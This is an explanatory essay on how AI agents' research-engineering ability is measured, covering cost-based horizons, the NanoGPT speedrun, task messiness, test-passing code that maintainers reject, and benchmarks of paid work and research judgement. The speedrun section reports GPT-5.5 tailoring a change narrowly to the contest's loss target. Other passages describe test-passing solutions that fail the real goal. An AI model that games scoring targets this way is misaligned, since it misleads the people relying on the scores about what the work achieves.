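A laboratory has to pay for every experiment and for the engineer or agent who runs it. Most benchmarks leave out these costs and set a time limit instead, although whether the human or the agent scores higher can depend on the limit, as it did on RE-Bench.

Many benchmarks also grade results as pass or fail, which is a poor way to measure open-ended improvement. If passing requires making a training program 10% faster, a 9% speedup scores the same as no change, and a 30% speedup scores the same as 10%. Testers then need many more runs to tell two agents apart.

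In July 2026, METR (2026) proposed the expenditure horizon, a measure that avoids both problems. It is the budget at which an agent and human researchers produce the same improvement. The agent is cheaper than the humans only below this budget.

### Where the curves cross

METR converts all costs into dollars. The cost of a person is their hours times their wage, the cost of an agent is the price of the tokens it reads and writes, and both may include GPUs for experiments. METR then plots improvement against total spending, with one curve for people and one for the agent.

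In an invented example, people speed up a program by 1% for every $2,500. For x dollars, the agent speeds it up by

1.5 × (1 − e^(−x/1000)) %

so it starts fast but can never gain more than 1.5%.

| Budget | Human improvement | Agent improvement |
|---|---|---|
| $500 | 0.20% | 0.59% |
| $1,000 | 0.40% | 0.95% |
| $2,000 | 0.80% | 1.30% |
| $3,650 | 1.46% | 1.46% |
| $5,000 | 2.00% | 1.49% |
| $10,000 | 4.00% | 1.50% |

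The expenditure horizon is about $3,650, but it makes sense to stop spending on this agent at about $1,320, because after that an extra dollar buys more improvement from people. By then the agent has made a 1.1% improvement that would have cost $2,750 in human labour, a saving of about $1,430. This assumes that people can continue from there at their usual rate. METR thinks this saving reflects the agent's economic value somewhat better than the horizon does, but finds it harder to estimate.

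If the agent made the same improvements at half the price, its horizon would rise only to about $3,750, because its curve is already almost flat where it meets the human line. The cost saving would rise to about $2,240. Although the horizon is in dollars, here it mostly measures how much improvement the agent can find before it stops making progress.

### Do agents really run out of ideas?

An agent that beats a person on a $1,000 budget won't keep finding new improvements if it is run again and again. METR compares optimisation to picking apples. If an agent can find only certain kinds of improvement, it soon finds most of them, leaving few for a second run.

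Cunningham (2026) argues in *Expenditure on Agents* that agents can usually either do a task more cheaply than people or not do it at all. The philosopher Toby Ord has asked whether this will last as agents take on longer tasks. If their costs grow faster than their time horizons, part of METR's upward trend in time horizons would come from rising spending. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, found in METR's data that the ratio of agent cost to human cost, for tasks at each model's 50% horizon, was not increasing.

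Even so, many cheap tasks can add up to a large bill. At list prices, the median OpenAI researcher's use of agents reached $2,400 a day in October 2026. METR assumes that human labour costs $150 an hour, so this is twice the cost of an eight-hour day of human work.

### The NanoGPT speedrun

METR tried its measure on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model (124 million parameters) to a loss of 3.28 as fast as possible on eight H100 GPUs. Contestants can change almost anything about the training. Between May 2024 and April 2026, 82 records cut the time from about 45 minutes to under a minute and a half, a 33-fold speedup.

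Developers outside the contest have adopted some of its ideas. One early record introduced Muon, a method for updating a model's weights during training, which the developers of Kimi K2 and GLM-4.5 later used. In an April review of the first 77 records, METR (2026) found that most of the speedup came from importing or adapting existing techniques, though a third of the later records introduced new techniques.

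Four records credit an AI system alongside a person. The most interesting came from a system called Station, which discovered that the compiled code had been silently ignoring one of the program's settings. People had missed this for months. It is the same kind of fault as the one in SmolLM3's random numbers. Nobody outside the team knows how much human direction or computing time Station needed to find it.

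### What does 1% cost in human labour?

METR interviewed two of the most productive contestants about six of their records. These had taken about 142 hours and made training 9.8% faster, or a little over 14 hours per 1% speedup. The contestants spent most of that time on ideas that failed. METR also had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the hours behind every record from its code and discussion. The model's estimates were too low on the six records with human figures, so METR multiplied every estimate by 1.58. This gave about 16 hours per 1% speedup for the records since January 2025, at a cost that METR rounds to $2,500.

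The true cost is probably higher. One contestant also spent about 500 hours over the year thinking and talking about ideas, which METR did not count. Spread over 18 records, that adds about 28 hours to each, more than the 24 hours the six records took on average. METR also did not count the work of outside researchers whose papers inspired some of the records.

The human line also excludes GPU costs, but this matters less. Each of the two contestants spent only $3,000 to $4,000 on computing across all their records, which is at most about $500 per record, compared with about $3,600 for labour. They mostly tried ideas on a single GPU, and one of them told METR that the bottleneck was "ideas, not compute".

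### What the agents found

METR gave six models one run each, starting from record 78, which takes about 86 seconds. Each agent could spend up to $10,000, including GPU time, over five days and had 32 GPUs available throughout. Experiments made up 70–90% of the cost of most runs, so the agents spent their money very differently from the contestants. METR thinks a better harness would make the runs much cheaper without changing the horizons dramatically, for the same reason as in the invented example.

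The agents' own scores made their progress look larger than it was. Training the same program twice gives slightly different results, so an agent that tries hundreds of versions and keeps the best-scoring ones will keep some that scored well by chance. GPT-5.5 alone produced about 650 versions. METR therefore reran every version that seemed to set a new best, along with the top three for every $500 spent, more than 40 times each.

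After these checks, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 had no gains left, and their horizons were zero. The other four models had horizons between $600 and $3,300. Claude Opus 4.8 did best, with a final speedup of about 1.5%, or 1.3 seconds. GPT-5.5 gained about 1% and had a horizon of $2,300. METR considers this equivalent to one or two human contributions, in a project that has taken roughly $250,000 of human labour.

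The speedrun's maintainer then reviewed the changes by Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. About 70% of the ideas were good enough to accept, but the maintainer described the agents' work as "mostly fiddling with knobs" and thought much of it would be less useful for other models. The maintainer's favourite change was GPT-5.5's rewrite of the dataloader. GPT-5.5 had timed each training step and found that the program could prepare the text faster.

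The maintainer would have rejected other changes as too brittle. In one, GPT-5.5 stopped updating parts of the model once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. This saves time in the contest but is too closely fitted to this target to be much use elsewhere. The changes the maintainer would have accepted accounted for roughly 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and half of GPT-5.5's. Reducing the horizons in proportion would leave about $2,000 for Opus 4.8 and $1,150 for GPT-5.5.

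### How much do the assumptions matter?

The dollar figures depend heavily on the cost of human work. METR recalculated the horizons with a lower and a higher estimate:

| Assumed human cost of a 1% speedup | Claude Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

METR says the ranking of the models is roughly preserved, but GPT-5.5 is slightly ahead at the lowest human cost. The $14,400 figure is also more than any run could spend, so it depends on what the agent would have found with a larger budget. The measured speedups of 1% and 1.5% are more reliable than any of these horizons.

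Starting from record 78 probably put the agents at a disadvantage, because it already included improvements made by AI and some of the easiest ones for an agent to find were gone. Starting from an earlier record can give agents an unfair advantage, because they may have seen later records in training. When METR tried record 12, from November 2024, Claude Opus 4.7 wrote that it would apply "known speedrun improvements" and named one from a later record. METR found no sign that any of the models had prior knowledge of the records after number 78.

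METR chose the speedrun because it has a single clear goal, steady progress and results that are cheap to check. Much of the research at a big laboratory has none of these advantages. Checking a new way of training a leading model can cost millions of dollars, so the price of an engineer or an agent is small by comparison. The cheaper researcher is whichever one needs fewer experiments to find a real improvement. An agent that beats a human on NanoGPT by running hundreds of variants could easily be the more expensive choice for this kind of research.

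The study also compares people working alone with agents working alone. A person who uses an agent well should beat both, but METR did not measure this combination.

### Newer models

According to The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric*, the study left out the newest models of the time, including Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The closest later measurement is *Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, published in August 2026 by Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and trains models. The company ran 18 models on another version of the speedrun. The goal in this version is to reach the same loss in as few training steps as possible, mainly by improving the optimizer, the part of the program that adjusts the model's settings.

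The agents started at 3,290 steps, had eight GPUs each and could not use the internet. The human record was 2,600, so an agent that reached 2,945 would have closed half the gap. These are some of the best runs, with percentages after 24 hours calculated from the step counts in Prime Intellect's *NanoGPT Speedrun Frontier*:

| Model | Gap closed after 24 hours | Gap closed by the end | Length of run |
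|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 41% | 82% | 8.7 days |
| Claude Opus 5 | 36% | 54% | 2.9 days |
| Kimi K3 | 24% | 52% | 3.6 days |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 16% | 39% | 3.0 days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 19% | 36% | 6.1 days |
| GPT-5.5 | 8% | 8% | 1.1 days |

Two runs of the same model were about 54 steps apart after a day, or 8% of the gap, so small differences mean little. Prime Intellect also started at least three runs for most models and continued only the most promising. But Fable 5 and Opus 5 were already well ahead of the best model in METR's study after 24 hours, and Fable 5 doubled its gain over the following week. The results are in steps and can't be converted into an expenditure horizon without a human cost per step, but they suggest that the newer models would have longer horizons.

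The better models won mainly by running experiments well. They repeated borderline tests before rejecting an idea, and retried failed ideas after the rest of the program had changed. Fable 5 also tried pairs of changes that hurt results separately but improved them together. None of the runs produced a fundamentally new method.

Agents were worse at coming up with new ideas in an earlier experiment, Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 could read the human contestants' work, and Opus needed 2,930 steps, beating the humans' then-record of 2,990. The two agents used about 14,000 GPU-hours, and people intervened about 100 times, mostly to check on progress. When Prime Intellect required every idea to be new, neither agent improved on the baseline. Some of the agents' apparent savings therefore depended on human research that was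 free to them.

The expenditure horizon will eventually stop working if agents keep finding improvements as their budgets grow. In a July note, METR (2026) explains that the crossing point becomes unstable when the human and agent curves have similar slopes, and that there is no finite horizon if the agent does better than people at every budget. Testers could then compare how much people and agents spend to get the same improvement. If people need $2,500 for a 1% speedup and an agent needs $500, the agent is five times cheaper, whether or not the curves cross.

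## What makes a task messy, and how much worse do agents do on messy tasks?

The NanoGPT speedrun is a tidy problem because contestants have one number to improve and can easily check any idea. To find out how much agents depend on this tidiness, Kwa and colleagues listed 16 properties that real work often has and benchmark tasks usually lack. Two contractors and a researcher then marked which properties each HCAST and RE-Bench task had. A task's messiness score is the number of properties it has, from 0 to 16.

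### The 16 factors

The properties fall into roughly five groups. Four of them make it hard to know what counts as success. The agent may have no way to check its answer as it works. The instructions may leave out something that affects the score, such as how to trade one aim against another. A person may have to do part of the scoring. The task may have a purpose that its stated conditions don't fully capture. For example, an agent that has to train a good small model might reach the required loss with a useless model that takes a minute per token.

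Three properties make mistakes hard to recover from. The agent may have a limited resource that it can't replenish, such as a fixed number of guesses. It may be unable to return to the starting point. Or it may be easy to do permanent damage, which METR defines as a more than 20% chance that a fairly weak practitioner would irreversibly lower the highest score they could achieve in the first half of the work.

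Four sources of messiness arise from changing surroundings or from other people and programs. The situation may change even if the agent does nothing, an opponent may exploit the agent's weaknesses, or the agent may have to coordinate several things in real time. It may also be hard to tell what the agent's own actions caused. Suppose the agent is tuning a computer cluster that sometimes slows down on its own. If the cluster slows down after one of the agent's changes, the cause could be the change, heavier traffic or chance.

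Three factors make a task less like an exercise. The task may come from real life without being simplified, it may require information the agent couldn't know in advance (such as how an unfamiliar system responds when probed), or it may have an unusual feature that rules out the routine approach. The remaining two factors are whether the agent has to modify itself or its tools, and whether it has to improve its own abilities across a wide range of tasks.

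Two tasks from earlier show how far apart messiness scores can be. The tidy one is the 56-minute HCAST task of writing a script to convert data files. The messy one is the manager's request to raise a model's score from 75% to 80%, including the training run that followed. These ratings are estimates based on METR's definitions, and METR's raters might disagree on a point or two.

| Group | Converting the files | Raising the score to 80% |
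|---|---|---|
| Unclear success (4 factors) | 0 | 3 or 4 |
| Expensive mistakes (3 factors) | 0 | 3 |
| Changing surroundings and other actors (4 factors) | 0 | 3 |
| Real and unfamiliar problems (3 factors) | 0 to 2 | 2 or 3 |
| Changing itself (2 factors) | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 0 to 2 | 11 to 13 |

An agent converting files can test its script on the supplied examples and start again without losing anything. In the training project, the team can't get back the GPU time it has used, the shared storage fills up during the run, and a slowdown could come from the hardware or the dataloader. The request also has an unstated purpose. Training the model on the test questions would probably get it to 80%, but nobody would want the result. The project gets no points in the last group, though it would if the agent were training its own successor.

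METR's tasks had an average messiness score of 3.2, and none scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15, depending on the paper. The list of messiness factors also omits unfamiliarity with the project, which makes real work hard for an outsider and mattered a great deal when METR tried agents on its own repositories.

### The effect on success rates

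Messier tasks also tend to be longer, so comparing success rates alone wouldn't separate the effects of messiness and length. Kwa and colleagues therefore used each HCAST task's length to predict how often agents would succeed, then compared the prediction with the actual result. For a given length, success rates were about 8 percentage points lower for each extra point of messiness (b = −0.081). If agents succeed at 60% of tasks of average messiness, they should succeed at about 44% of equally long tasks that are two points messier. Messiness explained about a quarter of the variation that length had left unexplained (R² = 0.251), so the two measures together still miss much of what makes a task hard for agents.

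The researchers also read through what the agents did and found that, without clear feedback, agents often couldn't tell whether they had the right answer. Two of the hardest tasks for their length involved guessing a hidden function when every attempt to learn more was costly. Agents were also slow to look things up. In one task, the instructions pointed to a file that explained how to use a program's interface, but agents typically guessed the commands and opened the file only after an error.

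The 8-point figure may exaggerate the general effect of messiness, because Kwa and colleagues chose factors that they expected to trouble the models of early 2025. Changes that make a task harder for people can also make it easier for a model. In one experiment, they took a task of finding a fact in a collection of documents, replaced the folder names with random numbers, gave the files meaningless names and made the question vaguer. People needed 53 minutes instead of 24, but OpenAI's o1 succeeded in 50% of its attempts instead of 34%. The original question mentioned an "AR report", and o1 often searched for those exact words, failed to find them because the document was called the "ARA report", and guessed. Without the misleading name, it searched more widely.

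Agents improved at about the same rate on messy tasks as on tidy ones. Kwa and colleagues split the tasks into less messy and more messy sets. On tasks shorter than an hour, success rates rose by about 40 percentage points in both sets between January 2023 and May 2025, with no sign of a plateau in the messier set. If that pattern holds for all work, messiness will delay automation by some fixed period but not prevent it.

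But the messier set stops at a score of 8, and research starts at about 9. The regression line can't simply continue into that range. A research paper with a score of 15 is almost 12 points above the average task, so the line would lower an agent's expected success rate by 96 percentage points, for example from 50% to an impossible −46%. METR's tasks don't show where the relationship between messiness and success must change.

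The properties may also be worse in combination. A small GPU budget is manageable if a verifier quickly shows which experiments worked, and an agent with no verifier can build its own checks if it can run as many experiments as it needs. An agent with a small budget and no verifier has to choose a few experiments and interpret them correctly. Training may widen the gap in performance between clean and messy tasks, because companies can train models directly on tasks that a program can score. Nearly all of METR's messy tasks are also scored automatically. Witkin lists this as a difference from real work and calls many of the tasks extremely unrealistic. The equal rates of improvement are therefore good evidence about moderately messy software tasks, but little evidence about research.

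### Work that passes the tests but isn't usable

Automatic scoring is the easiest of these differences to study, because researchers can have a program and a person judge the same work. In holistic scoring, as the person's judgement is called, the person usually judges whether the work is usable as a whole.

METR's *Research Update* (2025) tested an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet on 18 real tasks from two large open-source projects, stdlib-js and Hypothesis. The tasks had taken the projects' maintainers an average of 1.3 hours each. In one, the agent had to write a function that cuts a section out of a piece of text without splitting an emoji made of several smaller ones, such as a family emoji. The agent never saw the tests that the original programmer had written.

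The agent passed all the tests in 38% of its attempts. This is roughly what its time horizon of about an hour would suggest, so the jobs weren't unusually hard for it. METR's researchers then reviewed 15 of its submissions as pull requests, proposed changes that a project's maintainers can accept ("merge") or send back, and judged that none could be merged as submitted.

Only four of those 15 had passed the tests, and none of the four was finished. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor or missing documentation, three had formatting problems, and two had other faults that made the code hard to read or maintain. One hadn't done the main job correctly. The agent had still done useful work, since METR estimated that a person would need 26 minutes on average to repair each of the four, about a third of the time it takes to do such a job from scratch.

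Four submissions are too few to give a precise rate, and the reviewers were METR researchers, not the projects' maintainers. Both projects also have higher standards than most software needs. Many of the faults look easy to fix with better instructions, such as a reminder to write documentation.

For a larger study, *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), METR recruited four active maintainers, two from scikit-learn and one each from Sphinx and pytest. They reviewed 296 solutions to 95 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source Python projects, including these three. A program marks each solution by running tests. Five models from 2024 and 2025 had written the solutions under review, and 265 of the solutions had passed the tests.

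The maintainers also reviewed 47 human solutions without being told which solutions came from humans and which from models. The projects had originally accepted all 47, but the maintainers accepted only 68%. Reviewers disagree about code, and some of these problems were old. METR therefore scored the models relative to the human figure, so a model with a raw acceptance rate of 34% scored 50%.

Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. Models scored 24 percentage points lower on average when the maintainers graded them than when the tests did, compared with 35 points lower before the adjustment. The tests were rarely too strict. METR also had the maintainers review 31 failed solutions to 27 problems, and they found a valid solution to only one of those problems.

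The maintainers rejected solutions mainly because they didn't properly fix the problem, fixed it but broke other code, or worked but were badly written or ignored the project's standards. The mix of reasons changed as models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its passing solutions failed to fix the problem. A larger share of Claude Opus 4's failures were about quality alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 then improved mainly on quality. GPT-5 wrote noticeably worse code than the Anthropic models.

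The comparison is unfair to the agents because they had a single attempt, while human contributors usually revise their code after a maintainer comments on it. However, METR also made passing easier by telling the maintainers to ignore missing tests, a fault in all four of the passing submissions from 2025. The changes were also small, with human solutions averaging about 17 lines, compared with over 500 in the earlier study.

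It is much less clear whether the gap is growing. The models' maintainer scores rose about 10 points a year more slowly than their test scores, but the difference largely disappears if METR includes only models that were leading at release. In scikit-learn, the difference is reversed. All five models are now old, and OpenAI said in February 2026 that flawed tests and leaked solutions limited SWE-bench Verified's value for measuring the best models (reported in Baker, 2026, *Passing tests are not enough*).

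The same problem is likely to be worse in research engineering, which usually has weaker tests than these Python projects. For example, the bug that made Hugging Face's chat model ignore the pirate instruction didn't change the model's test scores.

### Two benchmarks of paid work

Two benchmarks apply human judgement to a much wider range of jobs. For GDPval, OpenAI chose 44 occupations from the nine industries that contribute most to the American economy, and had experts write 30 tasks for each occupation. For the Remote Labor Index (RLI), the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI collected projects that clients had already paid freelancers to do. *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) compares the two designs, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes RLI in more detail.

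| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks | 1,320, written by experts | 240 real projects from the website Upwork |
| Typical work | Reports, spreadsheets, research | 3D models, video, design, audio |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 29 hours (median 11.5) |
| What the agent gets | A request and any files it needs | The client's brief and input files |
| Graders | Experts who compare the AI's work with a professional's | Experts who compare the AI's work with the freelancer's |
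| Best score, February 2026 | 74% as good or better | 4% as good or better |

In one GDPval task, an account manager at a medical equipment company has to prepare a quote from a price list and look up which international standards apply. In one RLI project, a client wants a new 3D model of an engagement ring with a differently cut stone, along with realistic pictures of it in two colours of gold.

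Three graders judge whether a reasonable client would accept the AI's work on each RLI project as at least equal to the freelancer's, and the majority decides. This standard catches faults that a checklist could easily miss. Scale Labs found that early agents often produced childlike drawings, videos that stopped too soon, or pictures of a house whose design changed from one view to the next.

Human grading is also expensive, so the benchmark's developers built an AI judge that opens both sets of files and decides which a client would accept. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports that they adjusted the judge until it matched the human graders on older models, then tried it on two newer ones. The judge gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, compared with 6.3% from human graders, and Claude Opus 4.8 a score of 18.8%, compared with 8.3%. It still put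 the models in nearly the right order.

For example, one client wanted a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 supplied an attractive picture made with an image generator, but its actual 3D model was a crude, misshapen block. To notice the difference, a judge has to open the 3D model in the right software and inspect it, and AI systems are still poor at operating such programs. An AI judge can therefore miss the same things that the AI worker gets wrong. OpenAI had a milder version of this problem on GDPval, where its automatic grader agreed with experts somewhat less often than experts agreed with one another.

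### Why the scores differ, and how they have changed

Taken alone, GDPval results in February 2026 suggested that AI was about as good as professionals at most office work, while RLI results suggested that it could do almost nothing a client would pay for. In both benchmarks, experts judge whether the AI's work is as good as a person's, so grading can't explain much of the gap, but the tasks are very different. GDPval tasks mostly require documents and spreadsheets, which language models are good at producing, whereas RLI projects need images, sound and specialised programs. Some of the usual programs, including Photoshop, didn't run on the agents' Linux computers, so the agents had to use less capable ones.

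Project length seems to have little effect on how well agents do on the Remote Labor Index. When the Center for AI Safety grouped the projects by how long they took freelancers, agents did no worse on the longer ones. A professional can quickly transcribe music that an agent can't, while a model may take minutes to produce a digital drawing that would take a person hours. The Center for AI Safety therefore decided not to calculate a time horizon for this benchmark.

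The RLI's projects aren't especially messy by METR's list either. They come from real clients, and the graders consider whether the work suits its purpose, but the agent gets everything it needs at the start and submits its work once. The client can't answer questions or change their mind halfway through. Scale Labs left out any project that required direct contact with the client. GDPval tasks are equally self-contained. The low early scores on the RLI were therefore mostly evidence that agents were bad at visual and multimedia work, which is a minor part of research engineering.

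Scores on the RLI have since risen very quickly. The best was 2.5% when the benchmark came out in October 2025, and Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8% in mid-2026. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), an article from a Dutch news site, gives the ranking of 10 November:

| Model | Projects at least as good as the freelancer's |
|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 21.3% |
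| GPT-6 Astra | 20.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 17.9% |
| Gemini 4 (Argon) | 17.1% |

Part of the rise since 2025 comes from a better setup. The first agents had an hour and up to $30 per project. By mid-2026 they had up to 24 hours, $50 or more, over 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticised the work and sent it back for revision. But Fable 5.2 scored more than twice as high as Fable 5.1 in the same ranking, so better models probably account for much of the latest jump. Projects with many files that must be consistent with one another, such as a 3D model of a house that must look right from every side, are still among the hardest.

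GDPval has no comparable late-2026 figure. OpenAI now uses an internal successor, GDPval v2, with longer projects in consulting, finance and design. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 6.2 percentage points higher on it than GPT-6 Astra, but gives no score for either. Scores on the original GDPval were already close to the maximum in February, and some of its tasks had become easier with time, such as an analysis of the energy market in the first half of 2025, which a model can now write with hindsight.

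Other benchmarks are messier. APEX-Agents, which Brand and Burnham also reviewed, gives agents two-hour tasks from banking, consulting and law, and hides the relevant files among duplicates and half-finished work for other clients. The best score in February was 30%. Epoch AI went further by testing agents on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. The agents had to gather the context themselves, and Epoch AI judged the results as it would an employee's. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra met 65% of the requirements on average.

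That is much better than the result would have been a year earlier, but a model can meet 65% of the requirements without finishing 65% of the tasks. Most of the four submissions that passed METR's tests in 2025 had also met the most important requirement, and somebody still had to repair all four. In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on Epoch AI's tasks, including the two that led Epoch's capabilities index. None of them met the standard Epoch sets for employees.

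## How well do agents judge research when nothing scores it automatically?

Research judgement here means skill at deciding which question to pursue, whether to believe a result, and whether a piece of work is useful for its purpose. The engineer in the example week had to choose which possible causes of a low score to check, because there were too few GPUs to check them all. With SmolLM3, it was hard to decide whether to believe the results because the loss kept falling while a bug was damaging the model. The chat model that ignored the pirate instruction was not useful for its purpose, although its test scores looked fine. No program could have made these decisions for the engineers, and it can take weeks or months to find out whether they were right.

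### Why automatic scoring shapes what models learn

Much of AI's recent progress in coding and mathematics comes from reinforcement learning. A model attempts a problem many times, a verifier scores each attempt, and training makes the higher-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. This takes a huge number of attempts, so the scoring has to be fast and cheap. Software tests can run in seconds, but judging whether a new research direction will be worth six months of work takes much longer.

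Progress seems to have sped up most where checking is easy. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found that progress accelerated on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. It found no acceleration on WeirdML V2, where models have no external tools, a setup that recent training has not focused on. That comparison is weak because Epoch AI had only about a year of WeirdML data from before the first reasoning models. Still, progress may not have sped up in the same way on tasks that are harder to check.

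Thomas Kwa of METR argues that a new automatically graded benchmark tends to resemble models' training more closely than real work does, because any task a program can grade can also be used for training, and AI companies train extensively on such tasks. To avoid overstating real-world performance entirely, he argues, benchmark designers would have to make their tasks more realistic than the companies' training tasks, which is hard.

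The argument doesn't depend on cheating or leaked answers. It doesn't establish how large the overstatement is, since practice on gradable tasks could make a model better at everything else. Automatic scoring also affects which tasks a benchmark can include. METR's original time-horizon paper, in a passage Witkin quotes, acknowledges that automatic scoring tends to make tasks less open-ended and reduces the need for value judgements.

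### METR's two judgement tasks

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published an update that showed time horizons still growing exponentially and also included tests of judgement. In one test, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. METR's staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

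METR's staff design evaluations for a living, so they are well placed to judge. But usefulness to METR is a demanding standard, because it depends partly on what METR has already tried. A competent outsider could easily propose a sound design that METR didn't need. The result would be easier to interpret alongside the success rate of new employees' first proposals.

A count of useful designs can also hide improvement, since it stays at zero until a design is good enough to be useful. METR's other assessment does show some improvement, describing the performance of newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 on evaluation design as "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. That bar is presumably lower than being useful to METR's staff, or the two findings would contradict each other.

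*Three years of progress in 500 lines of code*, a LessWrong post, argues that people may notice no improvement in a model's research ideas for a long time while the underlying ability grows, then suddenly find the model useful. This possibility is a good reason to measure partial progress, but it isn't evidence that hidden progress is happening.

In METR's other task, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Philosophy is a sensible test of judgement because nobody can run an argument to see if it works, and a clear, fluent one may still depend on a bad premise. Engineers face a similar problem when a colleague offers a persuasive explanation for a strange result, but they can usually check it with another experiment. The philosophy task may therefore exaggerate how much trouble an agent would have in a laboratory.

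METR tested only public models. Matt Putz, one of the researchers, expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models fell short on them, but said a fuller understanding would take much more work. Two tasks are too few to determine how far agents' judgement lags behind their coding, or how fast it is catching up.

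The journalist Kelsey Piper is more impressed. Quoted in thezvi's blog post *AI #196*, she calls Google's Gemini Carbon and Neon models "currently unbeatable" at running an experiment and presenting a useful analysis. She says they highlighted the right results and sometimes suggested follow-up work she hadn't thought of. This is one person's impression, and Piper had already chosen the question, whereas METR's evaluation-design task probably left much more of that choice to the model.

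### What happened when people carried out AI ideas

Researchers can test the choice of question more directly by carrying out proposed research ideas. Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) did this in *The Ideation–Execution Gap* with 43 ideas for language model research, covering topics such as factual accuracy, bias and safety. Human experts wrote 19 of the ideas, and an agent based on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote the other 24.

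The ideas came from an earlier study in which experts scored the written proposals without knowing where they came from. The agent had looked up relevant papers, generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, removed duplicates and ranked the rest in a tournament. Si and colleagues let experienced researchers pick topics, then assigned them ideas at random within those topics. Each researcher had three months to run the experiments and write a four-page paper, and worked 103 hours on average. They could change details such as the choice of dataset, but not the central method. Another 58 experts then reviewed the papers and code, again without knowing the source of the ideas.

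These are the average scores out of 10:

| | Human ideas, as proposals | Human ideas, after the experiments | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, after the experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.9 | 4.9 | 5.8 | 4.7 |
| Excitement | 4.4 | 4.5 | 5.7 | 3.9 |
| Effectiveness | 4.8 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 4.1 |
| Overall | 4.6 | 4.0 | 5.4 | 3.4 |

As proposals, the AI ideas scored significantly higher than the human ones on all four measures. After the experiments they scored lower on all four, but that gap could be due to chance, because there were only 43 ideas and they varied a lot in quality. The fall in the AI scores is much firmer evidence, because comparing each idea with its own earlier score removes much of that variation. The AI ideas' scores fell significantly more than the human ideas' on every measure.

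Poor execution doesn't seem to explain the fall, since reviewers gave the two groups almost identical scores for code quality and for sticking to the original plan. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026), which retraces the study's reasoning, attributes the fall partly to the ideas and partly to how they were judged. Reviewers of a proposal often had to guess whether it would work, while reviewers of a finished project could look at the results.

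The agent's tournament may have made things worse, because choosing a few winners from thousands of candidates favours some that seem better than they are. Agents on the NanoGPT speedrun similarly kept versions that had scored well by luck.

The study also found that human experts' scores for the proposals were mostly only weakly related to the scores after the experiments. Among the AI ideas, proposals that reviewers found more exciting even tended to lead to less exciting results.

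### Forecasting which idea will work

Scoring ideas by carrying them out is far too expensive for training a model. Si and colleagues paid researchers $20 an hour plus a $600 bonus to carry out each idea, or about $2,660 per idea. Reviews added roughly $210 per idea. At those rates, scoring 10,000 ideas would cost almost $29 million before any computing costs. A model that could predict an idea's results from its description would be much cheaper.

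*Predicting Empirical AI Research Outcomes with Language Models* (June 2025) tests whether models can predict which of two research ideas will perform better on a set of benchmarks. The model receives descriptions of both ideas and a research goal defined by the benchmarks. Guessing would be right half the time, and OpenAI's o3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet did no better, even with an agent that looked up relevant papers. A model trained specifically for the task, using the same agent, beat human experts. The paper also tests this system on unpublished projects, whose results the system could not have read beforehand.

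AI beat experts at forecasting results in one study, while its own ideas disappointed in the other. These findings are compatible because choosing between two ideas is easier than thinking of a good one. The forecaster was also trained specifically for its task, whereas Si and colleagues' agent used a general-purpose model. And experts are not very good at forecasting results either, so beating them is less impressive than it sounds.

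Even a mediocre forecaster could save a laboratory a lot of money. Suppose 10 of a laboratory's 100 ideas would work, and a forecaster approves 60% of the good ideas and 30% of the bad ones. The laboratory would then test 33 ideas and find six that work. It would avoid two thirds of the experiments but miss four good ideas. If none of the 100 ideas were good, the forecaster could only help the laboratory spend less money finding that out.

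The forecasting study tested one part of research judgement, predicting which idea will raise a score, by checking predictions against benchmark results. Training improved this skill, much as it has improved coding, which is encouraging for anyone trying to automate research. However, people had already chosen the research goal and the benchmarks, so the forecaster learned only part of what it would need to judge whether a score is worth raising.

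*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (May 2026) extended this approach with a large set of comparisons built from public leaderboards. Small models trained on these comparisons forecast at least as well as the leading general-purpose models. The data cover only language research and may include errors from the leaderboards. The study also doesn't measure how much the forecasts help researchers choose ideas.

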